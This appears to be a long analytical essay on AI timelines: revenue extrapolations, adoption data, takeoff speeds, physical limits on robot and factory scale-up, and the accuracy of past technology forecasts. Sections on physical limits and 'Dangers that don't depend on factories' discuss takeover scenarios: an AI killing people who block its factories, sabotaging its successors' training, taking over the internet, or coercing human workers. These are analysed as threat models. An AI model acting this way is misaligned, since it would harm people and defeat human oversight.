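1. These jobs account for 46% of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests a worldwide figure of $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs.
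3. He then extrapolates the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, until it reaches $20 trillion.

If Nvidia's growth rate never fell, this would take seven or eight years. Erdil expects it to fall, because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. He prefers a curve in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He also doubts that AI research could race ahead of the rest of the economy, partly because compute for experiments is limited.

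Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on chips, which may be more or less than AI is worth to them. The sales of an AI company are closer to what Erdil wants to measure. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Over a full year, $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 294-fold increase. If revenue is multiplied by *g* each year, that takes

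log 294 / log *g* years.

The last column of the table uses a target of $2 trillion, in case AI does the same work for a tenth of the wages. Kapoor and Narayanan expect automation to drastically lower the price of a task, so the revenue of AI companies could stay well below the wages that AI replaces.

| Assumed growth of Anthropic's revenue | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
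| 12-fold a year, as in the past year | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter of 2026 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI computing capacity | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Doubling every year | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| 50% a year | 14 | 8.3 |
| 47% a quarter at first, with the growth rate falling 30% after each doubling | 19 | 5 |
| 20% a year | 31 | 19 |
| The same dollar increase every quarter as in the third quarter of 2026 | 230 | 22 |

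If growth slows as Erdil assumes, extrapolating from Anthropic's sales gives almost the same date as his own estimate, even though those sales grew far faster over the past year than he expected the industry to grow. But the dates no longer match if AI is cheap. Lowering the target to $2 trillion cuts the wait from 19 years to five, because it removes the last doublings, which are the slowest.

These times depend heavily on how quickly growth is assumed to slow, which the data barely constrain. This was also titotal's objection to the time horizon curve. The times are not forecasts for Anthropic, and starting from the whole industry's revenue would make them all shorter. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in a single quarter, a much sharper drop than Erdil's curve implies, but two quarters are too little data for a 20-year forecast.

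Revenue also depends on both what AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it. Slow growth could mean that AI can't do the work, or that firms are slow to use AI that can. Erdil's method is therefore better evidence about when the economy will change than about when a company will first have an AI that can do any remote job.

### Adoption in late 2026

By number of users, AI looks like one of the fastest-spreading technologies in history. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, while Tech.eu reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Both user counts grew by roughly half in a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. These are different companies, but the contrast suggests that recent growth has come more from heavy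 use by paying customers than from new users.

Most people still use AI lightly. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI a "rounding error in everyday life" and says many people see it as a better search engine or a way to make funny pictures. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring. Kapoor and Narayanan report similarly light use among doctors. A majority told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

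Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, which excludes firms that have bought a licence and done little with it. Under 4% said yes in autumn 2023, and just under 10% did in the summer of 2025. Such surveys ask small and large firms the same yes-or-no question and don't measure how much work the AI did. oliviahelens has a similar complaint about surveys of adults, which miss the AI that companies build into their own software, though revenue figures include it.

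The effect of AI on productivity is still hard to see. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May 2026 that American economic growth was average, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. A report from Stanford's AI100 study found in November that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). AI may still be useful to the firms that have it. If it makes a tenth of all work a quarter more productive, total output rises by about 2.5%. Spread over several years, that gain is easy to miss among the economy's usual ups and downs.

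American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, HRD America reported. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend. Neither Goldman figure measures AI's effect on employment well. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and one that stops hiring junior staff reports no layoffs. Still, there has been no mass unemployment, which would be hard to miss.

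### What would count against the thesis?

Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis that AI will affect the outside world slowly is hard to refute. They say many readers find it almost tautological, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. Even a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) inside an AI company wouldn't contradict it, because the SAR's effects outside the company could still be slow.

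Their prediction about 2027 is more open to challenge. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like that year, they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". Employment and economic growth have so far been consistent with that prediction, but the working day of an Anthropic researcher has already changed substantially.

Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The near-tie between professional forecasters and bots in the summer of 2026 is compatible with this. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, so the bots should now stop improving relative to the professionals. If the bots held a clear lead over several seasons, that would show the limit was higher than they thought. oliviahelens suggests that forecasting might follow chess,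 where teams of a person and a computer once beat computers playing alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. That would undermine Kapoor and Narayanan's broader claim that AI won't be more capable than people who use AI.

The thesis would also be in doubt if AI soon took over whole occupations. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 without supervision from start to finish. The first few exceptions would prove little, because some occupations are simple, but they would matter more if they included work where errors are dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such work to change last, so it would contradict one of their firmest predictions if a hospital system let AI make treatment decisions alone within a few years of the first good trials.

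It will take longer for economic statistics to show which side is right. Four years after Edison opened his power stations, nobody could have told from productivity figures whether electricity would take ten years or 40 to transform manufacturing, and ChatGPT is only four years old. The forecasts of November 2026 offer a better test. If top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) exists by the end of 2027 and businesses can buy it, only the obstacles Kapoor and Narayanan describe would keep it from doing most office work. Productivity growth in the early 2030s would then be strong evidence for their view if it were ordinary, and against it if it were several percentage points above normal.

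AI could turn out to be abnormal even without rapid growth. oliviahelens accepts much of what Kapoor and Narayanan say about slow adoption, but thinks it reveals more about institutions than about AI. On this view, AI could take 50 years to spread and still change human life more than any earlier technology. Another critic, in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that automating large parts of people's occupations would be nothing like the arrival of the internet. Productivity figures can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what AI will eventually replace.

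## How fast could science and industry move if AI did the thinking?

If AI took over the thinking in science and engineering, new batteries, materials and machines might arrive much faster, and the supply of workers might no longer limit how quickly factories multiply. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by this kind of physical progress.

### Cotra's yardstick

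Cotra asks how much faster hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft would improve if AI became able to do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028. She compares the new pace with the average pace at which people have improved these technologies over the past 20 years or so. If progress became 10 times faster, the batteries of 2030 would be as good as those people would otherwise have built in 2048.

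Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. In a fast takeoff, a software intelligence explosion produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to develop things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular machines. In a slow takeoff, AI can't improve that quickly until machines also build the chips, power plants and factories it depends on, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all. They think AI will make research modestly faster, or just offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

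How fast science and industry move determines how much a lead in AI matters. If they made 100 years of progress per calendar year, a country six months ahead in AI could soon be 50 years ahead in weapons.

People who agree on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive can still hold any of these views. They disagree partly about what AGI means, since people who expect it within a year or two often mean something milder by the term, and partly about what holds technology back. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Someone who takes both kinds of limit seriously should expect a takeoff that lasts decades.

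Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Denain and Ho, points out that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to build. They find it quite plausible that AI will improve very fast once it automates AI research, but are less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to building molecular machines. They suggest choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what equipment they have, and estimating how long the work would take. If a billion AIs at the level of top experts could do it in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

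### Five physical limits

Amdahl's law applies to laboratories too. If making and testing cells takes half the time in a battery project, that work would have to go five times faster to reach 10 on Cotra's yardstick, even if the thinking took no time. AI could get part of the way by running laboratories day and night, testing many recipes at once and using simulations to discard the weak ones. These methods would help much less where each experiment depends on the result of the last, or where a fault takes years to appear. Engineers can age a battery quickly by heating it and charging it hard, but they still need to know whether ordinary use ages it the same way.

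Denain and Ho give a good example of what theory can do alone. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder couldn't. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The calculation ruled out gunpowder, but engineers still had to build and test the engines. Few people worked on rockets for most of that time, so the delay is weak evidence of how long a large team would have needed.

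*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Tesla's Shanghai factory produced trial cars eight months after construction began. Factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Physics is the same in both places, so much of the difference must come from permits, labour and organisation. AI could help with organisation, but governments would still control the permits. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, suggests that robot crews working around the clock could finish a plant in three to six months. They would still have to lay the foundations before installing the machines, and then adjust the machines until the line worked.

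Chip factories may be harder. One commenter on Binder's analysis thought they could hold back the whole economy because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to get. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but he hadn't studied the problem in detail. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge because it is so valuable. She also thinks a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error, although that would again take time in the factory.

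In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that such stories explain the computer science at great length and the extinction in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh argues that the smarter side can't be expected to win in the physical world as it can in chess, because mining and shipping enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is.

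A better planner could choose nearer deposits and keep ships from waiting in port, but it couldn't make the ore richer. Binder's figures suggest that these limits matter less than Kaveh thinks. Transport and installation add weeks or months. Mining is only about 1% of output, and miners would need perhaps two to three times as much equipment to get the same amount of copper or nickel from poorer ore. Binder estimates that this would lengthen the doubling time of a fully automated economy only from 10.6 to 10.8 months. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time up toward two years.

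Robots are scarce too. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate. Each robot needs about six planetary reducers, which are gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers worldwide make three million reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them went into humanoids. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became so useful at the end of 2027 that money was no longer a constraint, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out the contribution of robots that help build other robots.

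AI could design robots that need fewer scarce parts, or redesign other machines so that clumsy robot hands could use them. Wear would be harder to plan for. Lee points out that a robot is uneconomic if a motor in its elbow fails after a week, and engineers find many such faults only through use. He is also wary because Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere six years ago and still haven't. Cotra thinks weak AI limits humanoids more than weak hardware does, in which case better AI would make existing robots more useful straight away. For now the market is small. In *Physical AI*, Palihapitiya (2026) cites Anthropic research that found robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of American working time.

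Trials on people are probably the hardest step to speed up. AI could propose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, and find suitable volunteers sooner. In 2020, companies went from the genetic sequence of the Covid virus to an authorised vaccine in under a year, partly because they overlapped stages of testing and partly because infections were so common that the trials produced results within months. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years still takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Clinical trials would therefore delay cures much more than they would delay industry, because new batteries and robots don't need them.

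### Factories that make more factories

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues for fast growth without assuming any new technology beyond AI and robots that can do people's work. We consume about four-fifths of what we produce. Building many more factories today would be pointless, because nobody would be free to work in them. If robots could do the work, the economy could put most of its output into making more robots, factories and power stations.

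A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. The economy would grow more slowly, because robots also need buildings, electricity and machine tools. Binder estimated the overall rate from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and data on the equipment each industry owns. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or every 20 months if half the output went to people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he allows production methods to adapt to cheap robot labour, which reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months.

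Those rates apply to an economy that already specialises in growth. Today's economy makes many consumer goods but few robots and machine tools, so Binder expects its first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

People could do some of the work while robots were scarce, though those who moved into factories would have to leave other jobs. Cotra imagines workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots can replace people. But he thinks an AI civilisation would need tens of millions of such workers, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots.

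Simulation would also help, especially where engineers understand the physics well. An AI could try thousands of factory layouts before construction began. Simulation is less useful for finding faults that nobody thought to model.

Economists disagree about how much this would matter. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research, whereas automating research alone might not. This fits Binder's argument and makes robots at least as important to growth as AI scientists. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are extremely optimistic about AI's capabilities but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4 to 5% more reasonable, which would double the economy in about 16 years. Their forecast conflicts less with Binder's than it seems to, because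 Binder starts counting once AI can do all human work, while they start now. Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP, and GDP could rise much less than output if goods became very cheap.

### From a million robots to a billion

Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so a stock of one million robots needs ten doublings to reach a billion.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a billion | Where the doubling time comes from |
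|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | An illustration of very fast growth |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | Binder's estimate with adapted methods, fast end |
| 8 months | 6.7 years | The same estimate, slow end |
| 1 year | 10 years | Binder's estimate with present methods |
| 20 months | 16.7 years | The same, with half of output going to people |

Most of the robots arrive near the end. After five doublings there are only 32 million, and the last doubling adds more than 500 million. If robots wore out after a year, going from one million to two million in a year would mean building two million instead of one million, because the original million would need replacing.

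Doubling factory capacity every three months is very hard if factories take eight months to build. Companies would have to be building more than five times as much capacity as they were running. With yearly doubling, they would be building only about 60% as much as they were running. Some forecasters defend very fast doubling by pointing to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Denain and Ho accept that this proves physical things can multiply quickly, but consider it weak evidence about machines. They also mention Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in weeks in an economy with abundant robot labour. Cotra adds that a very capable AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

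Lee expects going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. Binder's slower rates imply a similar timescale, even though Lee is much more sceptical about when the prototype will arrive.

*AI 2027* leaves two to three years between superintelligence and the takeover in 2030. In three years, a million robots become eight million if they double every year, but about four billion if they double every three months. Kaveh is therefore right that a takeover by 2030 depends on an industrial speedup that present methods can't provide. Yearly doubling would delay a build-up of that size by several years. This is a good objection to the date, but a much weaker reason to think the takeover will never happen.

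### Dangers that don't depend on factories

AI can attack computers without any new physical technology. Binder notes that, days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government temporarily restricted its export because the model was so good at hacking. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, which also doesn't require an industrial boom. An AI with unintended goals wouldn't need new factories to sabotage the training of its successors either.

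Biological weapons require physical work, but on a much smaller scale, so slow mining and a shortage of robots would offer no protection against them. Someone would still need materials and a laboratory, and experiments might fail or take months.

Military dominance through mass production would take longer. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives a country four times its rival's output, but the country first has to automate its industry.

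An AI that wanted to survive human extinction would also have to wait until machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. Cotra thinks such self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems still depend on tens of millions of people. That dependence wouldn't deter an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or a person who used AI to start a plague. It also wouldn't stop an AI from taking power while keeping people alive to work for it. Cotra warns that if an AI came to need only a few thousand people, it might get by with workers it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

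## How accurate were past forecasts of technological speed?

People have been predicting thinking machines and rapid industrial change for about 70 years. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so we can check those forecasts, though not yet the ones about the robots of 2030. Most people who published lists of future inventions got fewer than half of them right. Simple extrapolations of cost trends did better. The well-known forecasts that AI would soon take over whole jobs came true decades late or haven't come true.

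### What the largest study found

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues at a defence consultancy tested nine features that might explain why some technology forecasts are more accurate than others, including the type of technology and where the forecast was published. They found that only two mattered. Forecasts were more accurate when they were about the near future rather than the distant future, and when they used numerical methods rather than judgement. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

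New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a two-round project funded by the US Department of Defense. Analysts checked 310 forecasts in the first round. In the second, they collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055. They had to drop any forecast too vague to test, so the results apply only to forecasters who made specific predictions.

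Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts predicted events too late about as often as too early. This counts against dismissing short-horizon AI forecasts on the grounds that technology always takes longer than people expect. However, the finding averages over cautious and bold forecasts, and a forecast that is much bolder than most is more likely to be too early.

The scoring may also hide a tendency to forecast too early. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy, 2019) describes a follow-up study in which the same team treated almost every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. In 1975, for example, someone forecast which antennas deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the scorers recorded an error of 13 years. If the 2013 study scored forecasts in the same way, some of the forecasts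 it counted as "too late" were correct descriptions of the future.

Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, which Fye and colleagues couldn't explain. Albright (2002) found a similar pattern in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, which reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. One possible reason is that chips improved steadily for decades, which gave forecasters in these fields a reliable trend to follow.

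### Science fiction writers and futurists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted to test predictions by people who thought seriously about the future but weren't famous for having been right. He asked the research group Arb to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty, from common knowledge at the time to things no existing trend suggested.

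The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Predictions about what technology could do | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

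In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Counting the 69 ambiguous predictions as wrong would lower their combined score from 44% to 37%.

These scores are weak evidence about speed, because most of the predictions had no date. Arb assigned each undated prediction the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 of the difficult technology predictions had their own date and a clear outcome, and 11 of those were correct.

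The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none had a good record. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%.

Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who does the scoring. A supporter counted 127 of 147 predictions (86%) as correct or nearly so. Luu got his 7% from the Wikipedia list that the supporter had cited. Karnofsky describes two other projects that scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as they were true.

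Luu found better forecasters among people who knew one field thoroughly. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions about software right, and Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s described the rise of the web very accurately. Luu acknowledges that he picked these cases from memory because the forecasts were good, so they can't show how often experts succeed. Still, short-horizon AI forecasters are closer to Yegge than to Kaku in how well they know their subject, though like Kurzweil they rely on growth that speeds itself up.

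A success rate near 50% can be respectable or poor, depending on how confident the forecaster was. Few of the older forecasters stated a probability. The AI Futures Project does, so its forecasts are easier to judge in the long run but hard to refute with a single event. For example, a forecaster who gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2027 would not be clearly wrong if it didn't.

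The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from experts in a long study of political and economic forecasts. According to Open Philanthropy, these differed from how often the events happened by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead, and by 16 points on questions mostly three to five years ahead. So accuracy fell only slightly over the range that short-horizon AI forecasts cover. But non-experts did about as well, and Tetlock's questions concerned familiar events, such as elections, rather than something that had never happened.

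### Forecasts of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) uses a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Experts' predictions often differed by 50 years. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, far enough that the forecaster was unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

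Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column recording how each prediction was justified as one recording who was an expert. As a result, some people, including Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the original finding.

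Armstrong then compared the actual groups:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people working directly on human-level AI were the most optimistic. That could be because they knew more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection could make a group's median date about two decades too early, and that publishing mostly forecasts of early dates could add a bias of less than a decade. The same concern applies to today's forecasters, many of whom entered the field because they expected powerful AI soon.

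This problem affects surveys less because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reviewed 19 surveys, the first from 1972. Every surveyed group's overall forecast was later than 2030. Most groups surveyed after 2016 gave dates between 2040 and 2070, later than earlier groups had given.

Some individuals gave much earlier dates. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as his average. By contrast, it also quotes Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, who thought dangerous AI might be hundreds of years away. If TED-AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, Legg's forecast will look prescient and the surveys will have been at least a decade too late, though with so many forecasts, one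 was bound to be close.

The old joke that AI is always 20 years away is therefore a weak argument against the forecasts of November 2026, because it describes people who kept choosing a safely distant date. A forecaster who names next year will soon be shown right or wrong. Still, some people who named near dates in the past were badly wrong.

### Four early forecasts

The best-known failures concern systems that were supposed to do a complete task without help.

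| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years | 1985 | Has not happened by December 2026 |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | 2017 | Tesla missed the date; Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
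| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 or 2026 | Hospitals still train and employ radiologists |

Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would become chess champion, but it took about four times as long as they forecast. Deep Blue won largely through calculation, examining up to 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer could in 1968. Simon's broader forecast is already overdue by more than twice the time he originally allowed.

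Forecasts of self-driving cars show how much a prediction's wording can affect whether it counts as accurate. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, began giving the public rides in 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel. If those rides don't count, Brin's forecast was three years too early. Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to judge because both of his dates were too early. According to Luu, he predicted self-driving cars by 2010 and expected them to be everywhere by 2019.

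Hinton wrongly inferred what would happen to a job from progress on one part of it. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. He told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Earlier, he had refused to forecast more than five years ahead because "I don't think we can see much beyond five years", but his main date for radiology fell within that limit.

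These cases are famous partly because they failed. Forecasts of AI have also underestimated the speed of progress. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top player. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Extrapolating costs

Forecasts that simply continue a line on a graph have one of the better records, though many critics object to them. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six simple laws on cost data for 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer. For each year in the data, they fitted each law only to the earlier years and compared its forecast with the real cost.

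Two of the laws are well known. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost fall by a constant percentage each year:

cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

Wright's law has cost fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time, *x* is the industry's total production so far, and *B*, *m* and *w* are constants for each technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially, and when *x* grows at a constant rate *g*, the two laws are equivalent, with *w* = *m*/*g*.

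*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law forecasts too high or too low, Wright's law usually does too, by a similar amount. This similarity makes it hard to tell whether technology improves with time or with effort. It also means that agreement between the two laws is weak evidence for either.

More complicated laws made worse forecasts. One that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. This is a reason to worry about models of AI progress with many adjustable settings.

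Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts become unreliable, using 53 technologies. They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount each year, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so a bad year moves every later year as well. If a forecaster has *n* years of past changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm is

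*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*n*),

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the trend from limited data, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

The table shows the typical error for yearly shocks of about 15% (*K* = 0.15). A factor of 2 means the real value is typically about double or half the forecast.

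| Years ahead | With 3 years of data | With 10 years of data | With 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Real errors are somewhat larger, because Farmer and Lafond found that a good or bad year tends to affect the next one. But the table supports short-horizon forecasts. METR's fast trend in time horizons began only in 2024, which makes it a reasonable basis for a forecast about 2027, though not about 2046. Deciding which point on the trend corresponds to an automated coder is less reliable, and cost data don't help with that.

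### Solar panels and nuclear power

After adjusting for inflation, the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. From 1980 the decline averaged about 10% a year. Someone who extended that trend from 2010 would have expected prices to fall by 65% over the next decade.

Solar costs fell far faster than energy modellers projected. Rupert Way and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the models that inform climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a drop of about 80%, compared with 23% for the average projection and less than 46% for the most optimistic.

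Many of the models included a minimum price for solar power or a limit on how fast companies could install it. The industry passed these limits, though each may have looked prudent. Critics who argue that some bottleneck must soon slow AI could be making the same mistake, especially if they can't say where the limit is.

Experts can also be too optimistic, as they were about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, while the real cost of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled. Extrapolating the cost trends, upwards for nuclear and downwards for solar, would have produced smaller errors than trusting the experts in both cases.

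### How often does progress jump?

Extrapolation fails when a technology suddenly departs from its trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for such jumps in nearly 40 trends, including the size of ships, the range of artillery and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. She found ten events that each clearly advanced a trend by more than a century's worth of progress at its previous rate. The first atomic bombs, for instance, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

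The researchers chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so the study's share of trends with jumps is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general. Large jumps happen, but a forecaster who knew nothing else about a technology should not expect one in any given year.

Short-horizon forecasts vary greatly in how unusual they are by this standard. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled amounts to one extra year of progress per year, which is too small to be counted in the study. *AI 2027* estimates that its takeoff would fit about 118 years of human research into roughly one, which would make it one of the largest events on the list. The takeoff would happen in many quick steps instead of one leap, but there are few comparable examples in history.

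### Do the errors have a direction?

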